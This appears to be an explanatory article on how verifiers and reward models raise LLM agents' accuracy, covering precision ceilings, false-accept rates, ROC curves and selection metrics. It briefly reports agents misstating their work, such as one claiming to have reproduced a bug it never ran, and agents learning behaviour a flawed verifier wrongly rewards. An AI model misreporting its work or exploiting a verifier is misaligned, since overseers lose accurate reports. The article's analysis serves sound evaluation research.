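# How scaling verifiers and reward models affects the accuracy of LLM agents

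## What is a verifier, and how does it make an agent more accurate?

A verifier is a model or program that judges whether an AI system's attempt at a task is correct. Large language models (LLMs), the kind of AI behind ChatGPT and Claude, can get a task right on one attempt and wrong on the next. A verifier that can tell the right attempts from the wrong ones lets the same model solve more tasks. Verifiers had an early success in school mathematics in 2021. Researchers now use them on agents, which work through long tasks such as repairing software, and want to know whether making the verifier bigger, training it more, or having it do more work per check reliably makes the agent more accurate.

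### One task from start to finish

*SWE-agent* (Yang, Jimenez and colleagues, 2024) describes a language model as an agent when it repeatedly takes actions in an environment and receives feedback on them. The language model itself is the agent model, which many papers call the generator, the solver or the policy. The software around it, called the harness or scaffold, passes its commands to a computer and returns the output. A trajectory is the full record of one attempt. *Training Software Engineering Agents and Verifiers with SWE-Gym* (Pan, Wang and colleagues, 2025) writes it as a sequence o₁, a₁, o₂, a₂, …, oₙ, aₙ, where each o is something the agent receives (the task, a command's output, an error message) and each a is an action it takes.

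Much of the work on verifying agents uses the kind of programming task that *SWE-bench* (Jimenez, Yang and colleagues, 2023) introduced. The benchmark contains 2,294 problems from 12 popular Python projects on GitHub. For each problem, the agent gets the project's code, which averages 438,000 lines, and an issue, which is a user's report of a bug or request for a feature. It has to return a patch, a file that specifies which lines to change. The benchmark then applies the patch and runs tests. At least one of these tests failed before the project's own developers fixed the issue and passed afterwards. A median of 51 other tests check that older features still work.

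*SWE-rebench* (Badertdinov, Golubev et al., 2025) includes a full trajectory by GPT-4.1 on a task of this kind. A user of scikit-rf, a library for radio-frequency engineering, had noticed a bug in a plotting function. The function computes (1 + y)/(1 − y), which is undefined when y equals 1. Two lines of code were supposed to adjust y slightly in that case, but they checked a different variable, x. The agent searches the code for the function's name, opens the file, and replaces x with y in both conditions. It then lists three folders to find the project's tests, runs them all, sees no new errors, works through a checklist, and submits.

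The patch looks right, and it is the one the user proposed. But the agent never ran the faulty function, and said it had reproduced the bug by reading the code. It also didn't run the tests before its edit, so the fact that they passed afterwards shows only that the edit broke nothing they cover. The benchmark can check whether the patch is correct using tests from the developers' own fix. For a new bug, nobody has written those tests yet, so a verifier has to judge the patch without them.

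### Kinds of verifier

Some verifiers are ordinary programs. For questions with short answers, the program may check for an exact text match or treat equivalent mathematical expressions as equal. For code, it runs a test suite. If no suitable tests exist, a model can write some. In *R2E-Gym*, Jain, Singh and colleagues (2025) trained a model to write ten tests for each issue and combined them with the project's existing tests. They call this an execution-based verifier, whereas an execution-free verifier judges from the trajectory without running anything.

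A reward model is a verifier trained to give an attempt a numerical score. An outcome reward model scores the attempt as a whole. Pan and colleagues trained one on trajectories labelled as successes or failures. It takes the problem, the trajectory and the patch as input, and assigns probabilities to "yes" and "no" as the next word. The score is the probability of "yes" divided by the sum of the two probabilities. If "yes" has probability 0.6 and "no" 0.2, the score is 0.75.

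A process reward model scores every step, so it needs a label for every step in training. Labelling by hand is slow. According to V, Rathee and Anand (2025), in *Trust but Verify! A Survey on Verification Design for Test-time Scaling*, many teams instead count a step as correct if a model can still reach the right final answer from there within a fixed number of tries. (This is a proxy, and a forgiving one: a strong model may recover from a bad step.)

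Developers can also skip the training and prompt a language model to act as judge. Such a judge usually returns a single whole-number score, which is coarse. In *LLM-as-a-Verifier*, Kwok, Li and colleagues (2026) found that these scores tied in 27% of comparisons on Terminal-Bench, a set of tasks that agents carry out through a computer's command line. They instead average all the possible scores, weighting each by the probability the model gives it, so that two attempts which both round to 15 out of 20 can still receive different scores.

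These execution-free verifiers depend on what the trajectory contains, and a trajectory can mislead. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* gives the example of an agent that says it has booked a flight, when success depends on whether the database holds a reservation. A verifier with tools can check the database directly. The system in *Agent-as-a-Verifier* (Sun, Chen and colleagues, 2026) receives both the record of what the agent did and the files it left behind. LLMs in several roles break the attempt into claims, work out what the task requires, and propose and run checks. A fixed program then computes the verdict from the results. If no reliable check is available, the system withholds a full pass. Tool use overlaps with execution, since a verifier with tools can also run tests.

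### Where the verifier goes to work

The most direct use of a verifier is selection, where the system samples N attempts at a task, scores each one with the verifier, and submits the highest-scoring attempt. The modern form of this method goes back to *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems* (2021), in which Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues at OpenAI worked on a new dataset of school math problems. They trained one model to write solutions, sampled many solutions to each training problem, and labelled each by whether its final answer was right. They then trained a second model, the verifier, on these labels to estimate the probability that a solution is correct. For a new problem, they sampled many solutions and returned the one the verifier scored highest. They knew the labels were imperfect, since some solutions reach the right answer by bad reasoning. They credit Shen and colleagues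 with a similar method for mathematics at the same time, and Nichols and colleagues with an earlier sample-and-rank method for storytelling. None of these systems was an agent in the present sense, because they wrote each answer in one go without interacting with an environment.

A verifier can also help during an attempt by identifying errors for the agent to correct. The scikit-rf agent gave itself a crude form of this feedback when it ran the tests. Sun and colleagues return failed checks and counterexamples to an agent while it is still working, and report that the same agent then did better on Terminal-Bench, FrontierMath (mathematics) and CyberGym (security). Kwok and colleagues use their verifier's scores to track coding agents' progress, because the scores tend to rise as a trajectory goes on. That seems to be weaker evidence, because scores could rise simply as the work gets longer,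 even in failing attempts.

Verifiers can also be used to train the agent. In reinforcement learning, the verifier's score becomes the reward, and training makes high-scoring attempts more likely. A simpler method keeps only the attempts that pass and trains the model to imitate them. Pan and colleagues did this with test suites as the verifier. After training on 491 successful attempts, a model with 32 billion parameters went from solving 7.0% of the coding tasks in SWE-bench Verified, a 500-task subset of SWE-bench, to solving 20.6%. The verifier doesn't account for all of that gain, because the attempts came from stronger models, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

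Selection leaves the agent model unchanged and requires N attempts for every task. Training requires those attempts only while the model is being trained, and the finished agent can then work without a verifier, though it may also have learned behavior that the verifier wrongly rewarded.

### Counting solved tasks

Suppose an agent makes four attempts at each of ten tasks, and a verifier picks one attempt per task. The numbers are invented.

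| Number of tasks | Correct attempts per task (of 4) | Tasks where the verifier's pick is correct |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4 | 2 |
| 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 4 | 1 | 2 |
| 2 | 0 | 0 |

Pass@1 is the share of tasks that a single attempt solves. Of the 40 attempts, 16 are correct, so pass@1 is 40%, and a verifier that picked at random would also average 40%. Coverage, or pass@N, is the share of tasks for which at least one of the N attempts is correct, which here is eight of ten, or 80%. Best-of-N accuracy is the share of tasks for which the verifier picks a correct attempt, which here is six of ten, or 60%. No selector can score higher than coverage, because it can only choose among the N attempts.

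Coverage depends on N, so a figure for it means little without the number of attempts. To estimate coverage for k attempts from a larger batch of n, researchers ask how likely it is that k attempts drawn at random from the batch are all wrong. If c of the n attempts at a task are correct, the task contributes

1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k),

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k things from n. In the example, with k = 2, a task with one correct attempt out of four contributes 1 − 3/6 = 0.5, and a task with two contributes 1 − 1/6 ≈ 0.83. Averaged over the ten tasks, coverage is 40% for one attempt, about 57% for two and 80% for four.

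In the example, the verifier made no difference on four of the ten tasks, because every attempt was right on two of them and wrong on the other two. Such tasks are also common in the released set of five attempts at each of 89 Terminal-Bench tasks that Sun and colleagues used. All five attempts passed on 50 tasks and none passed on 3, so a verifier could affect the result on only the remaining 36. As agents get better at a benchmark, the number of tasks with mixed results will probably shrink, leaving less room for a verifier to improve accuracy there.

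### Why anyone expects this to work

There are two main reasons to hope that verifiers can make agents more accurate, and the better documented one is that repeated attempts at a task often include a correct one. In *Large Language Monkeys*, Brown, Juravsky and colleagues (2024) ran a coding agent up to 250 times on each issue in SWE-bench Lite, a 300-task subset. A single attempt solved 15.9% of the issues, while coverage, the share solved by at least one attempt, reached 56% with 250 attempts. Kwok and colleagues report coverage of 98.9% on Terminal-Bench, but they pooled trajectories from the benchmark's entire leaderboard, so the figure doesn't describe any single agent. Absolute scores have risen considerably since 2024 (Anthropic reports that models went from 40% to over 80% on SWE-bench Verified within a year), but the relevant comparison here is between one attempt and many.

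Reaching the full 56% requires choosing among the attempts with the benchmark's own tests, which someone with a new bug does not have. Pan and colleagues used a trained reward model instead and achieved part of the possible gain. On SWE-bench Verified, their agent solved 20.6% of tasks with a single attempt (pass@1), and at least one of 16 attempts was correct on 42.8% of tasks (coverage). Submitting the attempt the reward model scored highest solved 32.0%.

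Checking is also often easier than solving. Cobbe and colleagues took this as a reason to train verifiers, and *Variation in Verification* (2025) calls it "verification asymmetry". The idea is much older than language models. *The Future of Facts* (2026) traces it to the psychology of memory, where recognising something differs from recalling it unaided, and to the distinction in computer science between finding a solution and checking one (the P versus NP problem). The same paper notes that the assumption is fragile when verifiers are imperfect, and that in some documented cases models generate better than they verify.

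Comparisons that show checking a solution to be easier than finding one assume that the standard for checking is given. *Judging Is Not Enumerating* (2026) points out that writing the standard is itself an act of generation, so the advantage may vanish there. Running a test against the scikit-rf patch takes almost no skill, but knowing which test to write takes most of the understanding needed for the fix. *VerifierBench* (2026) supports this with an experiment in which 19 models wrote executable verifiers for 222 agent tasks. The verifiers rejected wrong solutions more reliably than they accepted valid ones. Most of the wrongful rejections examined came from verifiers that accepted no tested solution at all, which suggests faulty verifiers rather than usefully strict ones. How much easier checking is than solving therefore seems to depend on both the task and the standard, and needs to be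 measured for a new software issue.

### What "scaling a verifier" can mean

Papers use "scaling" a verifier to mean at least five different things. One is giving the verifier more parameters, the adjustable numbers whose count is the usual measure of a model's size. Another is training it on more data. For agents, this means more labeled trajectories, which require more agent runs and more tests to label them.

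A team can leave the model unchanged and spend more computation on each check. Kwok and colleagues score the same attempt several times and against several separate criteria, then average the scores. Other verifiers reason for longer before giving a verdict, or write and run more tests. A team can also add verifiers. Jain and colleagues combine a verifier that runs tests with one that only judges the trajectory, in the hope that the two make different mistakes. If they make the same mistakes, the second verifier uses more computation but does little to improve accuracy.

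Finally, the verifier may improve by training on judgments that it or its partner agent produced. The survey by V and colleagues includes a method that trains the solving model and the verifier together. The labels come from the models themselves, unlike those in ordinary training data, and a verifier that learns from its own judgments could become more confident in its errors.

Drawing more attempts gives the verifier more to choose from but doesn't improve its judgment, so it is not on this list, though it is often grouped under "test-time scaling" too. The five dimensions on the list are hard to separate. Using a larger model or adding a second verifier also increases the computation spent on each check, so an experiment that reports a gain from size has to show that the smaller model would not have gained as much from the same computation.

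## How do a verifier's mistakes limit the agent's accuracy?

Drawing more attempts raises coverage, the share of problems with at least one correct attempt, but the system still has to submit one of them. Brown and colleagues sampled 10,000 answers from Llama-3-8B-Instruct, an open model with 8 billion parameters, to each of 128 problems from the MATH benchmark of mathematics problems. Coverage was 82.9% with 100 answers per problem and 98.44% with all 10,000. They also tried picking a final answer by majority vote, by a reward model's score, and by a vote weighted by those scores. Over the same range, the method that improved most raised accuracy only from 40.50% to 41.41%. *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (Iyengar, 2026) later analyzed the same samples and likewise found that majority voting stayed near 43% accuracy while coverage reached 98%.

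Majority voting fails here because it picks the most common final answer, so a right answer that turns up twice in 10,000 attempts counts towards coverage but never wins the vote. A verifier that scores each solution could in principle pick the rare right answer, since right answers seem to usually come with valid reasoning. Brown and colleagues read 105 solutions with correct final answers to easier school problems and judged the reasoning valid in 96 of them, including 11 of the 15 from problems that the model got right at most a tenth of the time. How well a verifier picks out right answers then depends on how often it makes each kind of mistake.

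### The success formula

Iyengar derives an exact formula for a verifier that accepts or rejects each attempt. For a single task, p is the chance that an attempt is correct. The true-accept rate t is how often the verifier accepts a correct attempt, and the false-accept rate f is how often it accepts a wrong one. The system draws N attempts and submits one at random from those the verifier accepts. If the verifier accepts none, the system abstains, which counts as a failure.

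An attempt is both correct and accepted with probability a = t·p. It is wrong and accepted with probability f(1 − p). The verifier therefore accepts an attempt with probability

s = a + f(1 − p).

It rejects all N attempts with probability (1 − s)^N, so the system has something to submit with probability 1 − (1 − s)^N. Any accepted attempt is correct with probability a/s, and choosing at random among several accepted attempts doesn't change that. Multiplying the two gives

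success = (a/s) × (1 − (1 − s)^N).

More attempts push the second factor towards 1 but don't change the first, so success levels off at a/s, the precision ceiling. If the verifier never accepts a wrong attempt, the ceiling is 100%, and if it also accepts every correct one, the formula reduces to coverage. If it accepts right and wrong attempts equally often, the ceiling is p, which is no better than choosing an attempt at random.

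Rewriting the ceiling as odds makes it easier to see what the verifier contributes:

ceiling / (1 − ceiling) = p/(1 − p) × t/f.

The agent supplies the starting odds, and the verifier multiplies them by t/f.

The formula assumes that attempts are independent once the task is fixed, both in whether they are correct and in whether the verifier accepts them. An agent that builds on its own earlier attempts would break this assumption. Iyengar also warns that near-duplicate answers could bias the results, especially when N is large. (Repeated checks of one attempt need separate treatment, because an answer that fools a judge once tends to fool it again.)

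### What halving the false-accept rate is worth

Suppose a verifier accepts 90% of correct attempts, and its developers cut its false-accept rate from 10% to 5%. The table shows the resulting success rates for a hard, a medium and an easy task.

| Chance an attempt is correct (p) | False-accept rate (f) | 1 attempt | 4 attempts | 10 attempts | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.10 | 4.5% | 14.6% | 25.0% | 32.1% |
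| 0.05 | 0.05 | 4.5% | 15.7% | 30.2% | 48.6% |
| 0.3 | 0.10 | 27.0% | 64.3% | 78.2% | 79.4% |
| 0.3 | 0.05 | 27.0% | 67.9% | 86.2% | 88.5% |
| 0.8 | 0.10 | 72.0% | 96.9% | 97.3% | 97.3% |
| 0.8 | 0.05 | 72.0% | 98.1% | 98.6% | 98.6% |

The improvement raises the ceiling from 32% to 49% on the hard task, from 79% to 89% on the medium one, and from 97.3% to 98.6% on the easy one. Measured in odds, the verifier became exactly twice as good in all three cases, but the gain in accuracy ranges from just over 1 point to more than 16. A reported gain of "nine points from a better verifier" therefore depends on the agent and the benchmark as much as on the verifier.

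The number of attempts matters just as much. On the hard task, halving the false-accept rate raises accuracy by about one point with four attempts and five points with ten, because more attempts give the verifier more chances to accept a wrong one. Iyengar proves more generally that, compared with a verifier that makes no false accepts, false accepts lower the success rate by at most N × f, where N is the number of attempts and f is the false-accept rate. An experiment with four attempts per task could easily miss an improvement that would matter a great deal with fifty.

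### False accepts and false rejections

When a verifier rejects a correct answer, it wastes an attempt, but the system can draw another. If the verifier accepts a wrong answer, the system can end up submitting it. The rarer correct attempts are, the rarer these false accepts must be. If one attempt in twenty is correct and the verifier accepts 90% of those, the agent's accuracy can reach 90% only if the verifier accepts no more than about 0.5% of wrong attempts.

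*Give Up to Get More* (Bae, 2026) measures this limit for a method that shares a budget of attempts among many problems. The method uses a related model's past runs to pick a problem that looks solvable for each new attempt, and it stops working on a problem once the verifier accepts an answer. In replays of stored samples with a perfect verifier, it solved up to about 14 percentage points more problems than cycling through the problems in turn. Bae then added verifier errors on four hard sets of mathematics and coding problems, where between 1% and 9% of attempts were correct. A false-accept rate of 2% removed about 40% of the gain, and a rate of 5% left a gain of at most 0.6 points. Rejecting 20% of the correct answers hardly reduced the gain. The formula shows why a 5% false-accept rate is so damaging. If 2% of attempts are correct and the verifier accepts all of them along with 5% of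 the wrong ones, fewer than a third of the accepted answers are right.

False rejections still reduce accuracy. The ceiling depends on the ratio t/f, so if a verifier starts rejecting half of the correct attempts it used to accept, the ceiling falls as much as if its false accepts had doubled. With few attempts, there may also be no other correct attempt to accept. Iyengar tested a language model that judges patches, using attempts by the R2E-Gym agent on 492 issues from SWE-bench Verified. A single unfiltered attempt solved 32.5% of the issues. Submitting it only if the judge gave it a score of at least 0.5 lowered this to 25.1%, because the judge rejected correct patches and the system had no other patches to submit.

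### Why average rates mislead

The formula describes one task, so a benchmark score is the average of the formula's results over many tasks. Putting average rates into the formula gives the wrong answer. For example, Llama-3-8B-Instruct solves a MATH problem 27% of the time on average. If every problem were equally hard, ten attempts would give a coverage of 96%. The actual coverage is 61%, Iyengar reports, because the model almost never solves 44 of the 128 problems.

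Calculating the ceiling from the average p also overstates it. If p is 0.05 on half of a benchmark's tasks and 0.55 on the other half, the average p is 0.3. With t = 0.9 and f = 0.10, the two halves have ceilings of 32% and 92%, which average 62%. Using the average p would give a ceiling of 79%.

The verifier's own error rates also vary from task to task. The patch judge was more lenient on easy issues, for example, and Iyengar's predictions for the coding agent improved once they allowed for this. (As a forecaster of accuracy far beyond the attempts already drawn, the formula has a mixed record.)

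### Weak tests as verifiers

Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024) had already argued in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* that imperfect tests limit the accuracy that repeated sampling can reach. They used HumanEval and MBPP, two benchmarks of short Python programming tasks with fairly small test suites. The original tests served as the verifier, and the much larger test suites for the same tasks, HumanEval+ and MBPP+, determined whether a program was correct. For each model, they measured the share of programs passing the original tests that were correct.

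A system that keeps sampling until a program passes the tests can be no more accurate than the share of passing programs that are correct. If that share is lower for a weak model than a strong model's accuracy on a single attempt, the weak model can't match the strong one, however many attempts it makes. Stroebl and colleagues found that this was true of many weaker models compared with GPT-4o. Most of this effect came from a subset of tasks with poor tests. In one example, the task was to write a function that returns only the positive numbers in a list. CodeGen-6B wrote a program that also converted every number to an integer, and it passed because the original tests contained only integers.

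Their "probability of a false positive" differs from the false-accept rate f in Iyengar's formula. It is the share of passing programs that are wrong, 1 − a/s, and they found it to be higher for weaker models. The false-accept rate is the share of wrong programs that pass. Iyengar computed it from the same data and found that it was higher for stronger models, rising from 1.5% for Vicuna-7B to 31% for GPT-4o on HumanEval. Both findings can be true because stronger models write far fewer wrong programs. Suppose the weak model gets 100 of 1,000 programs right, the strong one gets 900 right, and all correct programs pass. About 14 of the weak model's 900 wrong programs also pass, making up 12% of its passing programs. For the strong model, 31 of 100 wrong programs pass, but they make up only 3% of its passing programs.

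Stroebl and colleagues also considered what happens when a wrong submission is worse than none, since a bug that reaches users can do more harm than a missing patch. Iyengar counts a wrong submission the same as none, so more attempts never lower success. Stroebl and colleagues instead gave a correct submission a value of 1 and a wrong one a penalty, then looked for the number of attempts with the highest average reward on HumanEval. When the penalty was four times the value of a correct submission, the best number was five or fewer for all four models they plotted, even though the attempts themselves were free. When the penalty was high enough, it was best to make no attempts.

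Their explanation is that tasks fall into two groups by difficulty. In a simple model fitted to Llama 3.1 8B, 58% of tasks are easy, with an 87% chance of a correct attempt, and 42% are hard, with a 13% chance. The tests accept every correct program and a quarter of the wrong ones. The first attempt therefore has a 56% chance of producing a correct program that is accepted and an 11% chance of producing a wrong one that is accepted. If the tests reject two attempts in a row, the task is almost certainly hard, and on the third attempt those chances are 15% and 21%. From then on, another attempt does more harm than good unless the penalty for submitting a wrong program is less than about 0.7 times the reward for a correct one.

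These benchmarks consist of single functions with tests written by people, and the experiment's design excluded false rejections. An agent repairing a real project would usually have to rely on tests written by a model, which can accept wrong code and reject correct code, so the experiment's numbers may not apply there. The argument for a ceiling still applies wherever some wrong attempts keep passing. A proof checker avoids the ceiling because its false-accept rate is zero.

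### Picking the highest score

Many systems, including that of Pan and colleagues, have no acceptance threshold and submit the highest-scoring attempt. As the number of attempts N grows, the submitted attempt comes from higher in the score range, so accuracy depends on the verifier's precision there. Iyengar proves that accuracy approaches the share of correct attempts at the very top of the range, provided that this share converges.

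Dorner, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *ROC-n-reroll*, describe the same limit with a ROC curve, which plots the true-accept rate against the false-accept rate as the threshold moves from strict to lenient. The area under this curve is the AUC, the probability that a random correct attempt scores above a random wrong one. With two attempts, the AUC is all that matters about the verifier:

accuracy = p² + 2p(1 − p) × AUC.

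Either both attempts are correct, or one is and the verifier has to rank it first. With very many attempts, only the start of the curve matters, where the threshold is strictest. If m is the slope of the curve there,

accuracy → m·p / (m·p + 1 − p).

This limit is the precision ceiling with t/f measured at the strictest possible threshold. If some correct attempts score higher than every wrong one, the limit is 100%.

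A hypothetical example with p = 0.3 shows how much these two regimes can differ. One verifier gives its top score to 20% of correct attempts and 1% of wrong ones, so with many attempts its picks are right 90% of the time. A second verifier gives its top score to 20% of correct attempts and 10% of wrong ones, so its picks are right only 46% of the time. The second could still have the higher AUC, and so be more accurate with two attempts, if it ranks the remaining attempts better.

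Dorner and colleagues prove that an agent's accuracy with a small number of attempts doesn't determine its accuracy with a large number. For any set of results from few attempts, there are verifiers that fit the results arbitrarily closely and end up at 100% accuracy, and others that fit them as closely and end up at 0%. Requiring the ROC curve to be concave rules out the fall to 0% but not the rise to 100%. They also compared Qwen3 verifiers with 4 billion and 32 billion parameters on GSM8K's school mathematics problems. The two did equally well when the system drew few attempts but differed when it drew more, so whether the larger verifier appeared to help depended on the number of attempts.

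Only measurement can show whether picking the highest-scoring attempt beats using a threshold. On the SWE-bench Verified attempts, Iyengar found that picking the highest score beat all three thresholds tested, and with 16 attempts it beat the best threshold by 4.4 points. The results on question answering were mixed. Weaver, which combines the scores of many weak verifiers, reached 86–93% by top score on MATH-500, a set of 500 mathematics problems, against about 81% for selection by judges that accept or reject. On GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, the same combined score reached only about 43%, while accepting or rejecting with a single call to a judge gave 46–49%. This can happen when a score sorts most attempts well but ranks wrong ones highest.

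### Correlation as a measure of verifier quality

For an idealised case, *Proof-Carrying Cognition* (Reddy M and Karmakar, 2026) sums up a verifier in one number and uses it to calculate what the verifier is worth in attempts. Each attempt has a true quality and a verifier score, both normally distributed with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and their correlation is r. The system submits the attempt with the highest score.

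The derivation is short. Quality can be written as r × score plus a random part that is independent of the score. Choosing the highest score gives no information about the random part, which therefore averages to zero. The expected quality of the pick is then r times the expected highest score, and the highest of N normal scores grows roughly like √(2 ln N). A perfect verifier has r = 1. For an imperfect one to match it, the number of attempts N′ has to satisfy

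r√(2 ln N′) = √(2 ln N), which gives N′ = N^(1/r²).

The square-root approximation is accurate only for very large N, and at smaller N it overstates how many attempts an imperfect verifier needs to match a perfect one. At r = 0.5 the exponent is 4, which implies that the imperfect verifier needs 10,000 attempts to match a perfect one with 10. For r = 0.5 and up to 16 attempts, Reddy M and Karmakar found that the approximation overstates the number needed by a factor of up to 24. Using the exact expected maximum instead reduced the error to 3.4%.

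This model has no precision ceiling. Quality keeps rising with the score without limit, so a weak verifier only slows progress. In Iyengar's formula, by contrast, the verifier always accepts a fixed share of wrong attempts, and making more attempts can't compensate for that. A buggy patch that passes every available test is closer to Iyengar's case.

The correlation model also predicts badly when its assumptions don't hold, sometimes too high and sometimes too low. In an artificial programming task with 4,096 attempts, a verifier with a correlation of about 0.5 achieved only 0.32 of what a perfect verifier achieved, while the model predicts about half. Reddy M and Karmakar then had Claude Haiku 4.5 write short Python programs and judge them without running them, and checked its judgments against the real tests. The judge's scores had a correlation of only about 0.12 with the test results,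 yet with 32 attempts per problem the judge achieved 0.74 of what a perfect verifier would have. Predictions based on the correlation were off by a median of 79 percentage points per problem.

The ordinary correlation coefficient is a poor measure here because it changes when the scoring scale is stretched or squeezed, while selection by highest score depends only on the order of the scores. This matters for the real judge, whose scores were coarse and bunched near the top of the scale. When Reddy M and Karmakar estimated the correlation from ranks and used the actual distribution of program quality, the median error on that judge fell to about 4 points. On the artificial task, an error of about 14 points remained. They attributed it to the verifier systematically overrating particular features of programs, which a single correlation cannot describe.

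## How is the gain from a better verifier measured?

Researchers measure a verifier either by how well its judgments match the correct labels or by how much it improves the agent's accuracy. A verifier can do well on the first measure but poorly on the second, because it may match the labels well overall and still pick poorly among several attempts at one task.

### Opportunity and loss

Best-of-N accuracy, the share of tasks on which the verifier picks a correct attempt, matters most to someone using the agent. On its own it reveals little about the verifier, since a strong agent would do well even if the verifier picked at random. Hong, Pesaranghader and Yun (2026), in *Hindsight Unlocks Robot Test-Time Compute*, split the gain over a random pick into two parts:

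gain over random choice = candidate opportunity − selection loss.

Candidate opportunity is how much better the best attempt in a batch is than the average one. Selection loss is how far the verifier's pick falls short of the best. If attempts are either right or wrong, the opportunity is coverage minus pass@1. For Pan and colleagues' coding agent, with 16 attempts per task, the opportunity was 22.2 points (coverage of 42.8% minus a pass@1 of 20.6%). Their reward model gained 11.4 of those points, so the selection loss was 10.8 points.

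Dividing the gain by the opportunity gives the recovered share:

recovered share = (best-of-N accuracy − pass@1) / (coverage − pass@1).

The share of the possible gain that a verifier achieves is 0% for a random pick and 100% for a perfect verifier. For Pan and colleagues it is 51%. The share is negative when a verifier does worse than a random pick, as happened in a study by Hong and colleagues, who worked with a simulated robot arm that has to grasp a moving bottle, not with a language agent. A random choice of movement succeeded in 47.5% of scenes, and their best verifier raised this to 69.0%. But a neural verifier trained directly on a small set of success labels managed only 43.7% when it could choose from all the candidate movements.

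The recovered share depends on the number of attempts. In Brown and colleagues' mathematics experiment, going from 100 to 10,000 answers per problem raised accuracy by less than a percentage point while coverage rose much more, so the recovered share fell from about 24% to 20% (taking pass@1 as 27%). Judged by that share alone, selection got worse, although the system solved slightly more problems. The share also omits the cost of running the verifier. Neither the share nor best-of-N accuracy measures how useful a verifier is as a training reward, since two verifiers that select answers equally well can differ in how well they work for training.

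### From pairs to larger batches

Pairwise accuracy is how often a verifier prefers the correct attempt when it sees one correct and one wrong. The AUC is the same quantity computed from scores, with a tie counting as half a success. For a batch of two attempts at one task, it determines the recovered share exactly. If p is the chance that an attempt is correct, subtracting p from the accuracy in Dorner and colleagues' formula leaves a gain of p(1 − p)(2 × AUC − 1). The opportunity is p(1 − p), so

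recovered share with two attempts = 2 × AUC − 1.

A verifier that ranks 60% of pairs correctly therefore recovers a fifth of the possible gain, and one that ranks 75% correctly recovers half.

With more attempts, the AUC is no longer enough, because mistakes near the top of the score range matter most. The textbook *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021) plots two ROC curves with the same AUC. At a false-accept rate of 10%, one reaches a true-accept rate of about 80% and the other only 50%. If one attempt in ten is correct, those rates give precision ceilings of 47% and 36%.

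Wang, He and colleagues (2026), in *Time to REFLECT*, compared pairs with larger batches for judges of research agents, which search for information and write reports with citations. They took records of such agents' work and had a language model insert one flaw at a time, such as a swapped citation or a search that drops one of the user's conditions. Two annotators checked the edits. A judge then scored the original and the flawed version separately, and succeeded if the original got the higher score. The best of 14 judges succeeded on 45.7% of pairs with reasoning flaws, 54.5% with tool-use flaws and 47.5% with flaws in the final report. (A tie counts as a failure here, so guessing would not give 50%. Two judges scored 0% on reasoning flaws, presumably because they mostly gave both versions the same score.)

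Accuracy dropped when the judge had to pick out the original from a group that also held four to seven flawed versions, more so when the flaws were in the trajectory than in the report. Wang and colleagues suggest that long trajectories are harder to compare than finished reports. That seems plausible, but some of the drop occurs because the original has to beat every alternative. If a judge had an independent 90% chance of preferring the original in each comparison, it would prefer the original to all of five alternatives only 59% of the time. Real batches can be easier than this test because they often contain more than one correct attempt.

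### Good scores, poor choices

*When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* (Landesberg, 2026) studied chatbot answers, not agents. It used 5,000 prompts from Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare chatbots, with four answers to each prompt. GPT-5 scored every answer from 0 to 100, and each answer also had a reference score. Across all the answers, the two scores had a correlation of 0.47, which many teams would accept, but picking the answer GPT-5 scored highest for each prompt recovered only 21.0% of the possible gain.

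The overall correlation is misleading because some prompts get better answers than others, and GPT-5's scores and the reference scores tended to be higher on the same prompts. Differences between prompts made up 74% of the variance in GPT-5's scores and 81% of the variance in the reference scores, but these differences don't help with choosing among four answers to one prompt. Landesberg therefore subtracted each prompt's average from its scores and correlated the remainders, which gave a within-prompt correlation of 0.27.

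Five other judges, tested on a shared sample of 500 prompts, showed the same gap:

| Judge | Overall correlation | Within-prompt correlation | Recovered share |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 0.87 | 0.70 | 69.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.59 | 0.42 | 47.7% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 0.56 | 0.47 | 43.6% |
| Gemini-2.5-flash | 0.47 | 0.27 | 23.8% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 0.31 | 0.23 | 18.6% |

The overall correlation ranks the five judges in the same order as the recovered share does, so it may be good enough for ranking judges on one fixed set of answers. It is much less useful for predicting the size of the gain, and it becomes unreliable when the answers change. Landesberg had a fifth, deliberately bad answer to each prompt. With the same judge, adding this answer raised the overall correlation from 0.47 to 0.82 and the recovered share from 21.0% to 67.2%. The recovered share is therefore also informative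 only to the extent that the alternative answers are realistic.

Ties caused much of the loss. GPT-5 used only about 20 different scores, so 67% of pairs tied, and on 99% of prompts at least two answers shared the top score. In a separate test on 7,000 pairs, Landesberg asked GPT-5 to compare the two answers directly. Ties fell from 59.8% to 3.9% of pairs, and the recovered share rose from 21.1% to 61.2%. Pairwise accuracy, with ties counted as half, rose from 60.5% to 80.6%, and the formula for two attempts converts these accuracies into the same recovered shares. Including 500 easy pairs with a deliberately bad answer inflated those shares.

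The improvement did not carry over to batches of four. With GPT-4.1-mini as the judge on 100 prompts, comparing every pair recovered 12.3% of the possible gain, compared with 26.2% for separate scores. With GPT-5 on 40 prompts, the shares were 68.6% and 79.8%. Comparing pairs also used more than twice as many tokens (the chunks of text that models process). Both samples are small, but the results are reason enough to test a verifier at the batch size in which it will be used.

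Overall and within-prompt correlations are closer when answers are either right or wrong and most of the variation is among answers to the same prompt. On 512 mathematics problems, Landesberg found an overall correlation of 0.38, a within-prompt correlation of 0.30 and a recovered share of about 30%.

### Why pooling tasks flatters a verifier

The AUC has the same weakness when researchers compute it over all tasks at once. Most of the pairs then consist of a correct attempt at one task and a wrong attempt at another, a choice that no verifier ever faces in selection. Esfandyaridoulabi, Arkoh and colleagues (2026), in *Disentangling Task Difficulty from Run-Level Failure in Agent Failure Prediction*, write the pooled figure as

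pooled AUC = w × (AUC within tasks) + (1 − w) × (AUC across tasks),

where w is the share of pairs that come from the same task.

In one example, the same agent attempted two tasks from SWE-bench Verified ten times each. It solved one task nine times and the other once. Suppose a predictor ignores the attempts and scores each one by its task's solve rate. There are 100 pairs of a correct and a wrong attempt. In 81 of them, the correct attempt is on the easy task and the wrong one is on the hard task, and the predictor ranks all of these correctly. It misranks the one pair where this is reversed, and the other 18 pairs are ties within a task. With ties counted as half, its pooled AUC is 0.90, though within either task it does no better than chance.

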